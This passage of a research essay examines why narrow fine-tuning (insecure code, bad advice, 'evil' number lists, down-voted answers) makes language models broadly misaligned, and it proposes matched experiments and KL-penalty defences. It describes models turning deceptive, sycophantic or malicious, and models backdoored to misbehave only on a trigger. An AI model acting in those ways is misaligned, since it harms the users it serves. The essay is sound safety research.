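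Another commenter on Bostock's post described an idea that would fit both results. Treat the model as a mixture of characters, each with its own probabilities for what to write, and treat fine-tuning as something like a Bayesian update on the mixture. For two characters a and b with weights w_a and w_b, training on data D gives

new w_a / new w_b = (w_a / w_b) · P(D | a) / P(D | b).

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.001 under the polite assistant and 0.01 under a crude joker. That answer shifts the odds tenfold towards the joker, who may also be more willing to give reckless advice. An answer with a probability of 0.00001 under the assistant and 0.000001 under a malicious character is far more surprising, but it shifts the odds tenfold away from the malicious character. In this picture, a high loss under the assistant allows another character to become more likely, and the content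 of the answers determines which one, but nobody has shown that gradient descent updates a model this way.

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) provides the clearest case for surprise. Training a model to express unpopular aesthetic preferences made it broadly misaligned, while training it on popular ones did not. Neither set is harmful, so harm can't explain the difference. One commenter on the scatological experiment saw a pattern in which data unlike the model's usual output (unpopular tastes, scatological answers and perhaps insecure code) causes misalignment, while ordinary-looking data (secure code, insecure code written on request and popular tastes) does not. The commenter suggested checking this with the original model's loss per token.

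That check would help but would not be conclusive, because an unpopular taste is also evidence about the person who holds it. Someone who likes what most people dislike may be a contrarian, and contrarians may be more willing to shock. A better test would be to fine-tune on popular preferences expressed in wording to which the model assigns very low probability. If that also caused misalignment, it would be hard to attribute the effect to the character of someone who holds those preferences.

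Surprise also has trouble explaining why different datasets cause different kinds of misbehaviour, because a larger update could explain more misbehaviour but not a different type. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports such a difference after training on profanity, another kind of text that violates a chatbot's habits more than most people's ethics.

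### Insecure code on request

Betley and colleagues had already tried to separate the vulnerable code from what it implies about the assistant. In their original data, the assistant secretly adds a vulnerability to code for a user who trusts it. In the control, the user asks for the same vulnerable code, for instance for educational purposes, and the assistant complies. The control removed the broad misalignment, so they suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters, and not just the content of the messages.

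This fits the content explanation well. The answers in the two datasets are identical, so a model that learned only to write vulnerable code would have learned the same thing from both. But the original data is what a character who quietly sabotages users would produce, while the control data is consistent with the helpful assistant.

But the request also makes the answers less surprising. Suppose the original model gives the token that introduces the vulnerability a probability of 0.05 without the request and 0.6 with it. The loss at that token falls from 3.0 to 0.5 nats and the summed residual from 1.9 to 0.8, so the size explanation also predicts a weaker effect. Scoring the same answers under both prompts with the original GPT-4o would show how much of the surprise the request removes. If it removes little, the size explanation fails here, but if it removes most of the surprise, the control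 cannot distinguish between the two views.

A third possibility is that the model learned something bad but shows it only when the user asks for vulnerable code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a word. A request for vulnerable code might act as a trigger too, and none of the eight test questions contains one. Adding such a request to the test prompts would check this.

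An experiment could better separate intent from surprise by keeping the user unsuspecting but making the bad code expected. The prompt could include several files full of vulnerabilities, so that more vulnerable code is the likely continuation. If training on those examples still caused broad misalignment, surprise would not be the reason.

In another control, Betley and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests. Such compliance should be very improbable for a safety-trained model, yet these models became compliant without showing the same broad misalignment. This is some evidence against the size explanation, but most of the surprise may lie in the first few tokens, where the model would normally begin a refusal. Once an answer has opened with "Sure", the rest may be fairly easy to predict, and the average loss could be lower than that of insecure code.

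The secure-code control differs from the insecure code in both harm and surprise, so its final result is weak evidence about either. Betley and colleagues also tested the models during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on each dataset and tested it every ten steps, including how much probability it gave to misaligned choices. Both datasets changed these probabilities quickly at first. The curves separated only after about 40 steps, when misaligned choices kept becoming more probable in the insecure-code models but levelled off or became less probable in the secure-code models. The early change presumably reflects what the datasets have in common, such as answers consisting only of code. The difference in misalignment came later, when gradients are usually smaller.

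Betley and colleagues got a similar result from data with hardly any visible content. They used a system prompt (a standing instruction) to tell GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue lists of numbers, and left the prompt out of the training data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Training GPT-4o on them produced misalignment, most strongly when test questions had the same format as the training data. Lists that GPT-4o wrote without a system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful assistant, produced almost no misalignment.

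Numbers that a model samples from its own probabilities without a system prompt have no excess loss, while the "evil" numbers must have some. The misaligning data is again both more surprising and more harmful in its associations. The missing control is a strange but harmless system prompt, such as one that makes the model obsessed with gardening. If the resulting numbers were as improbable as the evil ones but training on them caused no misalignment, that would be strong evidence that harmful content, rather than surprise, drives the broad effect.

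### Bad advice, refusal training and subtle errors

Wang and colleagues found that bad advice misaligned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o about as much as the safety-trained version. This is compatible with the size explanation if both models assigned the advice equally low probability before fine-tuning. Checking this would require each model's loss on the correct and incorrect answers before fine-tuning, especially on the tokens that make an answer wrong. If the helpful-only model's loss on those tokens were 0.5 nats and the safety-trained model's were 3, the helpful-only model's residual would be much smaller, whereas losses of 3 and 6 nats would give nearly equal residuals. Similar misalignment despite a large difference in residuals would be strong evidence against the size explanation.

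Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a safety-trained reasoning model, and a helpful-only version of it with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong answers about health, law and car maintenance. Many of the models became significantly misaligned, and the helpful-only models were substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

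The arithmetic of the two methods suggests why. Suppose the model is choosing between a good and a bad token, and chooses the bad one with probability p_b. Supervised fine-tuning on the bad token raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p_b. Reinforcement learning that gives the bad token R more reward than the good one raises its logit, on average, in proportion to R · p_b(1 − p_b), because it can reward the bad token only when the model chooses it.

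| Probability of the bad token | Push from supervised fine-tuning | Average push from reinforcement learning (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Supervised fine-tuning updates the model most strongly on improbable answers, while reinforcement learning rarely samples them and so barely reinforces them. If the helpful-only model was more willing to give bad answers from the start, reinforcement learning had more of them to reinforce. Wang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it trains on its own answers. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require training text with a high loss, though it may still require a large update. Nearly all of these runs eventually reached the limit of their reward, and Wang and colleagues tested the latest checkpoint that was still reasonably coherent, so the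 models could have changed a lot by then.

In the supervised experiments, subtly incorrect advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously incorrect advice. The content explanation can naturally account for this, because an assistant that hides an error among plausible technical details looks deceptive, whereas one that tells people never to see a doctor might be joking.

The size explanation seems to predict that the obvious errors would misalign the model more, but only if they are more surprising over the whole answer, and they may not be. Once an answer has said that doctors are useless, the rest is fairly predictable, whereas a technical answer can introduce a new and unpredictable mistake in every sentence. Testing this would require measuring the excess loss of both sets and the residuals token by token, and counting misbehaviour in the satirical replies that the judge excluded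 as incoherent. If the obvious errors had clearly larger residuals and still misaligned the model less, size could not be the main cause.

### Human answers about chemistry

GPT-4o wrote all the advice in that experiment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues wanted data written by people, because a model can pass on traits through text it generates even when the text looks harmless. They took chemistry questions from an archive of online question-and-answer forums and built two datasets, one pairing each question with its highest-voted answer and the other pairing it with its most down-voted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the down-voted answers caused more.

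Harmful content does not easily explain the effect of the top-voted answers. Other chemists had judged them the best available, and correct advice from GPT-4o caused no misalignment in Wang and colleagues' tests. One obvious difference is that people wrote the top-voted answers. People on forums write tersely, digress and correct each other, so their answers should surprise a Qwen model much more than a chatbot's would. People also wrote the down-voted answers, in reply to the same questions, so comparing the two sets suggests that bad content adds to the effect.

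Neither inference is safe without the losses before training, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compare only the losses after it. Down-voted answers might be stranger in style as well as worse in substance. Top-voted answers may be brusque, or frank about dangerous reactions, in which case their content isn't entirely harmless. Rewriting both sets in the model's own style, with the chemical claims unchanged, would help separate style from content. If the rewritten good answers stopped causing misalignment and the rewritten bad ones didn't, style would explain the effect of the good answers, and content would explain the misalignment that remained.

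Fine-tuning on human text may also cause broad misalignment partly by making a model less coherent. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's alignment score in the chemistry study isn't independent of coherence, so a muddled answer can lose points without being malicious. They had the judge rate harmlessness separately, which avoids most of this problem.

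### The direction of the update

If surprise does not fully determine the broad effect, the direction of the update must account for some of the difference. Springer and colleagues point out that a random change to n weights has, on average, only a fraction d/n of its squared length inside any given set of d directions. For a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 safety-relevant directions, that is one part in 3 million. A change entirely within those directions could be about 1,700 times shorter than a random one and still move the model just as far along them.

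Fine-tuning on an unrelated task might therefore seem safe. Springer and colleagues argue that it often isn't, because an update can turn towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and ∇g its matrix of derivatives. After a short time t of gradient descent with very small steps, the weights have changed by

Δθ ≈ −t · g + (t²/2) · ∇g g.

Even if g has almost no component in the sensitive directions, ∇g g can have one. Movement along those directions then grows as t². The damage is roughly proportional to the square of that movement (by the Fisher approximation), so it grows as t⁴. If g points into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows as t².

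So two datasets with equally large first gradients could harm alignment at very different rates, and the difference might not show at the first step. That would fit with misalignment appearing late in the insecure-code runs. But the t⁴ law describes only early training by plain gradient descent, and it assumes that the bend towards the sensitive directions exists. Springer and colleagues could not measure the bend because doing so takes too much computation for models of this size.

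Their overlap score combines direction and size, but one of their datasets allows a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned models on either 100 harmless instructions chosen at random from the Alpaca collection or 100 others from the same collection whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples. After full fine-tuning, Llama's harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.76 with the random examples and 3.70 with the selected ones, about the same as with bad medical advice (3.65). Qwen scored 2.92 with the random examples and 3.68 with the selected ones.

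Neither set contained harmful text, and both had the same number of examples, so gradient direction is a plausible cause. But the selection may also have favoured large gradients, since it compares gradients by their dot product, which grows with their length unless they are normalized. If the selected examples worked by moving the model into the sensitive directions, the overlap score should have clearly separated them from ordinary data, and it did not. With LoRA, the selected examples left Llama no more harmful than the random ones (1.18 against 1.31). The ratings are also of answers to openly harmful requests, so they measure lost refusals more than malice towards an innocent user.

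Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested gradient direction on the insecure-code data itself. They took a Qwen and a Mistral model already misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code, and collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then computed gradients for these answers and for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, and scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers.

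The result is an AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is unrelated to whether an example is insecure.

| Model | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In the misaligned models, insecure code and talk of enslaving humanity would change the weights in somewhat similar ways, and the similarity is striking in Mistral. But the AUCs from before training are the ones that bear on why insecure code misaligns a model, and they are much less impressive. With 6,000 examples on each side, sampling chance would move the AUC by only about 0.005, so Qwen's 0.552 is probably a real tilt, and a small tilt can add up over thousands of examples. In Mistral, however, the secure examples initially resembled the harmful answers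 more than the insecure ones did, and the model still became misaligned.

The link between bad code and general malice may form during training, as the bending of the update would allow. Alternatively, the high AUC after training may come from the secure examples. A model that has just learned to write insecure code gives secure code a low probability, and training on secure code is known to reverse the misalignment. The gradients of secure examples may therefore point away from harmful answers, which would raise the AUC even if the insecure gradients pointed in no particular direction. The method also covers only the last four blocks of the network, while Wang and colleagues found their toxic-persona feature in the middle layer, so it may miss much of the early connection.

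The similarity is also quite specific to the model. When Reddy and colleagues swapped Mistral's and Qwen's harmful answers, misaligned Mistral gave an AUC of 0.832, but misaligned Qwen gave only 0.247.

Gradient direction predicted better in their second experiment, on ordinary data. They used a small Qwen model without special fine-tuning to score the 939,343 examples of Tülu 3 by gradient similarity to unsafe answers, then removed the top fifth. A Llama model trained on the rest gave in to 30% of attacks with an optimized jailbreak suffix, down from 38% with the full data. Removing the fifth that a language model judged least safe instead gave a rate of 39%, so the examples' visible content was a poor guide to their effect here. Again, though, the test measured resistance to jailbreaks, not emergent misalignment.

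Other work uses the prompts instead of the weights to predict where the change will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) represents each test question and the training data by the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was to the centre of the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that test prompts whose internal representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts shifted in a more similar direction. In the better of the two layers they examined, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions.

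Both results concern the kernel, the term that determines how training on one prompt affects the model's answers to another, and neither requires the training answers to be surprising. They also complicate the idea of a single malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* finds no general direction of misalignment that transfers between misaligned models, and argues that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Wang and colleagues, however, could raise and lower misalignment in several GPT-4o models using the same feature. Those models were all fine-tuned from the same original, mostly on advice that GPT-4o had written in the same way, so they may have had more in common than the models in the newer study.

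## Comparing good and bad data at equal loss, KL divergence or parameter change

In a matched comparison, researchers fine-tune copies of the same model on good and bad data, make the two runs equal on a measure such as loss, KL divergence or parameter change, and check whether the bad data still generalizes more broadly. Nobody seems to have published one for emergent misalignment. Two searches of arXiv on 4 December 2026 found none, but they would have missed forum posts, where several of the experiments with harmless data first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* leaves two relevant measures of training data, perplexity and gradient matching, to future work.

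One could match the runs on the data's excess loss, the drop in loss during training, the change in the model's answers, or the change in its weights. Runs that match on one of these can still differ on the others, so the four comparisons test somewhat different things.

### Benign controls with the same prompts

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* comes closest to a matched comparison. It introduces a benchmark called EMERGE and applies it to eight open-weight models and thirteen harmful datasets. Twelve of the datasets have a control that pairs the same prompts with harmless answers. The control for the thirteenth, insecure code, shares only its domain and format. Harmful and control runs use the same training settings. The models then answer questions from outside the training domain, which test for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and abusive language.

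The benchmark expresses each change as a share of the room for getting worse. If r₀ is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate after it, the score is

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

The average was 0.233 after harmful data and −0.023 after the controls. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* attributes the difference to the answers, not to the prompts, the format or fine-tuning itself. That seems right, but the answers differed in probability as well as harmfulness, and the benchmark does not compare the runs on loss, KL divergence or parameter change.

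Fine-tuning on two datasets with the same settings can change the model by different amounts. Each training step covers about 16,384 tokens, so a dataset with longer answers takes more steps to get through. One pass over 6,000 examples takes about 92 steps if they average 250 tokens and 183 if they average 500. At the same learning rate under AdamW, the second run could move each weight about twice as far.

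The same training settings can also affect models very differently. They had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, whose average score was 0.001. Even training it to hallucinate did not make it hallucinate more on new subjects. One suggested reason is that the model's unusual architecture lets the adapters reach the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Without a measure of how much fine-tuning changed the model, it is hard to tell whether it resists misalignment or learned very little.

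### Data with equal excess loss

To match the data before training, researchers could have the original model write good and bad answers to the same prompts, using a different instruction for each kind. Scoring the answers with and without the instruction gives an estimate of their excess loss, the part of the loss that training could remove. The researchers would then sort the answers into bins by excess loss and draw equal numbers of good and bad answers from each bin.

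The good and bad datasets may hardly overlap in excess loss. Good answers in the model's own style have almost none, so a researcher who keeps only the overlap ends up with the strangest good answers and the mildest bad ones. It would be better to create the overlap on purpose, for example by asking for sound medical advice in the style of an old almanac. The style would make the good answers improbable, though the bad ones would still be improbable for a different reason, their substance.

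The good and bad data still differ in how surprise is spread across tokens, and the same total surprise gives larger summed residuals when it is spread evenly. Ignoring the entropy of the text, an almanac style that adds 0.2 nats to each of 100 tokens gives summed residuals of about 36, while a bad answer with four tokens of 5 nats each gives about 8, although both total 20 nats. A comparison at equal excess loss could therefore favour the good data. Matching the whole distribution of token losses, not just the total, would reduce this problem.

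If surprise explains the difference, good and bad data matched in this way should generalize about equally broadly. The content explanation predicts that the bad data would still generalize more broadly. A remaining gap would suggest that premise 1 isn't the reason for it, but would not count against the size explanation as a whole, because the bad data could still have changed the weights more, as it would under Adam if its gradients were more consistent.

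### Runs stopped at an equal reduction in loss

Another option is to keep the data unchanged and compare checkpoints at which both runs have reduced their loss by the same amount. Raw loss is good enough for this because training doesn't change the entropy of the data, so it cancels when the final loss is subtracted from the initial loss. It is better to measure loss on held-out examples from the same dataset, because loss on the training examples also falls through memorization.

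With q as the distribution of the training answers, π₀ as the original model and π as the fine-tuned one, the reduction in loss is

D(q‖π₀) − D(q‖π).

If a run learns its data completely, the second term is zero and the reduction in loss equals the excess loss at the start. It also equals KL(π‖π₀) on the training prompts, because π and q are the same there. For runs that stop earlier, the reduction in loss is a less reliable measure of how much the answers have changed.

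Matching runs by how much their loss falls may not work if the model already fits the good data well. If the good data starts with an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token and the bad data with 0.8, the largest reduction both runs can reach is 0.1 nats, only an eighth of what is possible for the bad run. In most of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, misalignment appeared only once the model had mastered most of the task, so a comparison this early might find no gap because neither run had generalized yet. The scatological experiment would be easier to match. Its scatological run started at about 6 nats and its control at about 3, so stopping the scatological run at 4 would match the control's fall from 3 to 1.

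A model can also keep changing after its loss levels off. Zhang and colleagues found that on some harmful datasets the loss dropped quickly and then plateaued. On such a plateau, many checkpoints have nearly the same loss after very different amounts of training. Runs compared at equal loss would still differ in their number of steps and their path through weight space.

Plotting the broad change in behaviour against the reduction in loss over the whole of both runs would be more informative than comparing the runs at one point. If the size of the update explains the difference, the two curves should have the same shape, with one going towards better behaviour and the other towards worse. If the content of the data matters, the curve for the bad data should be steeper.

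### Equal KL divergence on neutral prompts

A researcher can also match the runs on how much the model's answers have changed. They can measure this on neutral prompts, such as requests for a recipe or a summary, which a decent and a malicious assistant would answer in much the same way. They then compare checkpoints from the two runs with equal KL(π₀‖π) on these prompts, or penalize KL divergence during training and adjust the penalty until the values agree. The prompts must not resemble the test questions too closely, because matching the runs on them would then equalize part of the outcome being measured.

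Two fine-tuning runs can have the same KL divergence from the original model but change it in very different ways. In the earlier example, a rise in malicious answers from 0.01% to 20% gave a KL(π‖π₀) of 1.34 nats. Good data that removed those answers entirely and changed nothing else would give only about 0.0001 nats. A good run that reaches 1.34 nats must therefore get almost all of it from other changes, such as tone, length or layout.

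Very low values cause the opposite problem, because they can close the gap between good and bad data whatever its cause. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per answer allows the share of misaligned answers on the same prompts to rise by at most about 2 percentage points. If the neutral prompts are close to the test questions, matching at that level would leave almost no room for a gap. A useful test would need a divergence large enough to permit broad misbehaviour, where the size explanation predicts little or no gap and the content explanation predicts a clear one.

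Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, did half of such an experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each, and minimized

loss + λ · KL divergence from the original model.

They computed the KL divergence on the training data, not on neutral prompts. They measured broad misalignment with the eight questions from the insecure-code work, each in three formats, and narrow misalignment with 30 held-out questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, broad first and narrow second.

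| Penalty weight λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |

As the penalty increased, broad misalignment fell sooner than narrow misalignment on every dataset. At λ = 0.03, the medical model gave bad medical advice as often as without the penalty, but its broad misalignment had dropped by about half. At λ = 0.1, its broad rate was down by 92% and its narrow rate by 31%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern with the medical data at λ = 0.1. Its broad rate fell from 35.4% to 2.5% and its narrow rate from 64.3% to 37.7%. Small differences mean little, because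 each figure comes from a single run and Kaczér and colleagues report the smaller model's legal result at λ = 0.1 as both 3.0% and 2.2%.

This fits premise 4, since models that had to stay closer to the original misbehaved less outside the training domain. But the penalty may do more than limit the size of the change. It applies at every token of the answer, so it discourages a general shift in manner that alters many tokens and does little to reduce the loss. Changing only the few tokens that make the advice wrong incurs a smaller penalty. The penalty could therefore lead the model to fit the same data more narrowly.

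The results don't measure the gap between good and bad data, because Kaczér and colleagues ran no penalized training on good data. Using the same λ for both would not have been enough, because the model can move further under the same penalty when it has more to learn from the data. The test also had almost no room to show improvement, because the original model gave misaligned answers only 0.08% of the time. It gave none after training on good medical advice without a penalty.

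The penalty can also block harmless learning. In one task, Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators so that, for example, a plus sign meant multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the altered versions to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty at λ = 0.1 it stayed at its starting level of 0% or 1%. The penalty did not have this effect on questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in later-stage training data, where the score was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers came from a passage in the prompt, which may have made them less surprising than one would expect from the rarity of the language.

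Another of their methods is closer to a KL limit on neutral prompts, though they do not describe it that way. They had the original model answer harmless prompts from a general collection and mixed these answers into the harmful training data. If the answers are sampled from π₀ at temperature 1, the excess loss on them is KL(π₀‖π), so training on them penalizes that divergence on the harmless prompts.

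Adding such answers equal to 5% of the medical dataset reduced broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model from 19.8% to 4.5%, and adding 50% reduced it to 0.6%. Narrow misalignment stayed at 53% to 54%, slightly above its original level, so the model could learn the harmful task fully and still rarely misbehave elsewhere. Kaczér and colleagues do not report the KL divergence on the harmless prompts, but the result suggests that matching the good and bad runs at a low KL divergence would remove most of the bad run's broad misalignment, leaving little to compare.

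Limiting the size of a change doesn't always have this effect. Kaczér and colleagues also penalized the distance between the two models' internal activity. This penalty hardly changed broad or narrow misalignment at any weight across a hundredfold range, so it was probably too weak to restrain the training.

### Weight updates rescaled to equal norm

The fourth design needs no further training. After both runs have finished, one computes the parameter change Δθ of each and multiplies it by a constant c before adding it back to the original weights:

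θ = θ₀ + c · Δθ.

Multiplying a LoRA adapter's scale α by c scales the update's norm by the same factor. If the bad run's update has a norm of 8 and the good run's has a norm of 5, setting c to 0.625 for the bad run gives both a norm of 5. Repeating the comparison at several shared norms takes little compute and shows whether the result depends on the norm chosen.

For small changes, the broad effect is approximately ‖∇M‖ ‖Δθ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the update. When the good and bad updates have equal norms, only φ can differ, so this design isolates the direction of the update better than the other designs do. The two updates should then have about the same broad effect if size alone explains the gap, whereas the bad update should still have a larger effect if direction matters.

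Two parameter changes with equal norms may still reflect different amounts of learning. Under Adam, part of a parameter change comes from noise, particularly when the model has little to learn from the data. Suppose the good run's change has norm 5, made up of a useful part of length 3 and noise of length 4 at right angles to it. Scaling this change up to norm 8, to match the bad run, raises its useful part only to 4.8, while the bad run's useful part might be 7.5. Repeating each run with the examples in several different orders and averaging the weight changes would cancel much of the noise.

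Rescaling also produces models that did not occur in any training run. Halving an update does not necessarily halve its effect, and the model may no longer perform even the narrow task. Enlarging an update can make the model incoherent, so it seems safer to shrink the larger update than to enlarge the smaller one, and to report coherence and narrow-task performance at every norm.

Earlier results give some reason to doubt that a parameter change with a larger norm has a broader effect. In a 2026 paper that Kaczér and colleagues summarize, Soligo and colleagues found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller parameter change than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain. The broad solution was also more stable. A KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. Harmful data may therefore generalize broadly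 because the broad solution needs a smaller parameter change, which is nearly the opposite of premise 4. However, these experiments compared two ways of learning bad behaviour, so they don't show how large a change good data makes.

### When harmful content causes the larger change

A result from any of these designs would be easy to misread, because harmful content may itself make the change large. If so, equalizing the change removes part of the content's effect.

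Suppose the broad effect of a run, in percentage points, is twice the size of its change to the model, plus 3 if the data is harmful. Suppose also that good data changes the model by 1 unit and bad data by 4. The good run's effect is then 2 points and the bad run's is 11, a gap of 9. If both changes were the same size, the gap would be 3. The other 6 points come from the bad run's larger change. If the harm in the answers made that change larger, harmful content accounts for all 9 points, not only the 3 that remain at equal size.

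Statisticians call a quantity that passes on a cause's effect in this way a mediator, and the 3 points that remain are the direct effect. A matched comparison estimates the direct effect. If the result were zero, harmful content could still cause broad misbehaviour by causing a large change. A zero result would rule out only the version of the content explanation in which the gap remains when the changes are equal.

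The direct effect may also depend on the size of the change at which runs are matched. If a malicious character becomes dominant only after a large update, good and bad runs could look the same when matched at a small change and very different when matched at a large one. Comparing them at only one size would then be misleading, even if the result were accurate for that size.

Matching the datasets can itself create a difference between good and bad data. A good dataset that changes the model as much as a bad one probably does so because of an odd style or unfamiliar facts. These could make the model less coherent or lower the judge's scores for reasons unrelated to morals. The good data would then seem to improve the model less than it would in an ordinary style.

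Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by varying harm and surprise separately, using four datasets with the same prompts: ordinary good answers, surprising good answers, bad answers that the prompt makes likely, and surprising bad answers. Comparing the two good datasets would show the effect of surprise without harmful content. Comparing the two bad ones would show whether training on harmful answers still generalizes broadly when the model expects them. Researchers would still need to measure loss, KL divergence and parameter change in all four runs, but they would not have to make these equal across runs.

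### Ceiling effects

Even a perfectly matched experiment can show a gap between good and bad data that comes from the measurement scale. Suppose a model gives good answers 95% of the time. Fine-tuning on good data raises the rate to 99%, and fine-tuning on bad data lowers it to 75%. The changes are 4 and 20 percentage points, so the bad data seems to have five times the effect.

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.94 at 95%, 4.60 at 99% and 1.10 at 75%. The good data raised the log-odds by 1.65 and the bad data lowered them by 1.85, almost the same amount. Dividing each change by the largest change possible in its direction gives the good data the larger effect. It raised the rate by 4 of a possible 5 points, or 80%, while the bad data lowered it by 20 of a possible 95, or 21%.

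| Scale | Effect of good data | Effect of bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +4 | −20 |
| Log-odds | +1.65 | −1.85 |
| Share of the available room | 80% | 21% |

Percentage points matter most to anyone using the model, but log-odds suit the size explanation better, because training pushes on logits, and equal pushes up and down change the log-odds of a two-way choice by the same amount. Starting from 95%, a log-odds change of 1.65 raises the probability to 99% or lowers it to about 78%. This asymmetry in percentage points may explain some of the apparent gap in well-behaved models.

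Log-odds magnify tiny differences near 0% and 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99.8% is as large in log-odds as a fall from 67% to 50%, but in a test with 1,000 answers, a single answer could cause the first fall. If the model gave no bad answers before training, as was the case for GPT-4o on the eight questions, its starting log-odds are infinite. A better test would compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed good and bad answers, which can change even when sampling never produces a bad one. It could also use questions on which the model starts out mediocre.

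The score in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adjusts for how much room misbehaviour has to rise, but not for how much it has to fall. In the example, misbehaviour starts at 5%, so bad data gives Δ = 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 and good data gives Δ = −0.04/0.95 = −0.04. Even removing all misbehaviour would give only −0.053, so good data can't score well on this measure, however much it improves the model. The problem is worst for hostility to humans, which the eight models showed in under 1% of answers before training.

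On the benchmark's deception test, deception could rise or fall, since the models already deceived in 40% to 70% of answers, or about 54% on average. Here the controls did improve behaviour, scoring −0.114, while harmful data scored 0.429. Deception fell by roughly 5 percentage points with the controls and rose by about 21 with the harmful data, which are changes of roughly 0.2 and 0.9 in log-odds. On either scale, the harmful data had around four times the effect.

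Other behaviours with room to improve showed no such gain from good data. Sycophancy did not change on average after the controls, and hallucination became slightly more common, with a score of 0.029. So a ceiling can't explain the whole gap in this benchmark. However, the models may have had less to learn from the good data, and the runs were not equal in loss or in the size of the change. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one run.

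### Starting from a misaligned model

If the original model is misaligned, good answers are the surprising ones and can improve its behaviour a lot. If the size explanation is right, the gap between bad and good data should then shrink or reverse. In summarizing their re-alignment of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues say that 200 benign samples fully suppressed the misalignment that 6,000 insecure-code examples had produced. Good data looks far more powerful per example here, although the model may have become misaligned well before it had been trained on all 6,000.

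Rao and colleagues reduced misalignment even faster. After risky financial advice had misaligned their Qwen model, its misalignment rate fell sharply within five training steps on safe answers, a total of 40 examples. They tested checkpoints with 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The rate also fell with a rank-1 adapter, which can change each layer in only one direction. Training on risky advice a second time did not misalign the model again.

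If the optimizer was Adam, five steps could move each trained weight by only about five times the learning rate. The risky phase before those steps had lasted about 700 steps. The change in the weights was therefore probably very small, yet behaviour changed broadly, which is hard to reconcile with breadth depending on update size alone.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers of similar length. According to their abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared. According to the body of the paper, the model still realigned soon after the data changed, but a second round of risky advice could now misalign it again. It is therefore unclear whether equal lengths made realignment slower or only less lasting, but in either case length had affected the original result. One possible reason is that a model that has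 just learned to write long, careful answers gets better alignment scores on any question.

The experiments of Kaczér and colleagues offer a way to test whether surprise to a misaligned model is what makes good data effective. To choose harmless examples for mixing into harmful data, they scored each one by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model,

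with a small constant in the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer much more surprising than an aligned one does. They obtained the misaligned models from other domains than the one under test, and left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding 5% of these examples worked better than adding 5% at random on all four datasets. On medical data, the broad misalignment rate was 1.5% with the selected examples and 4.4% with random ones. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the selected examples did better on code and medical advice and slightly worse on legal and security advice. These results modestly support the role of surprise. But the score also favors answers that a misaligned character would be unlikely to give, so it selects for content as well as surprise.

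Retraining a misaligned model differs from misaligning a good one because the misaligned model was well behaved until recently, and its weights are still close to the original's. Good data may only have to undo a small recent change, which could be much easier than teaching good behaviour for the first time. Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o does not have this history, but it was hardly misaligned to begin with.

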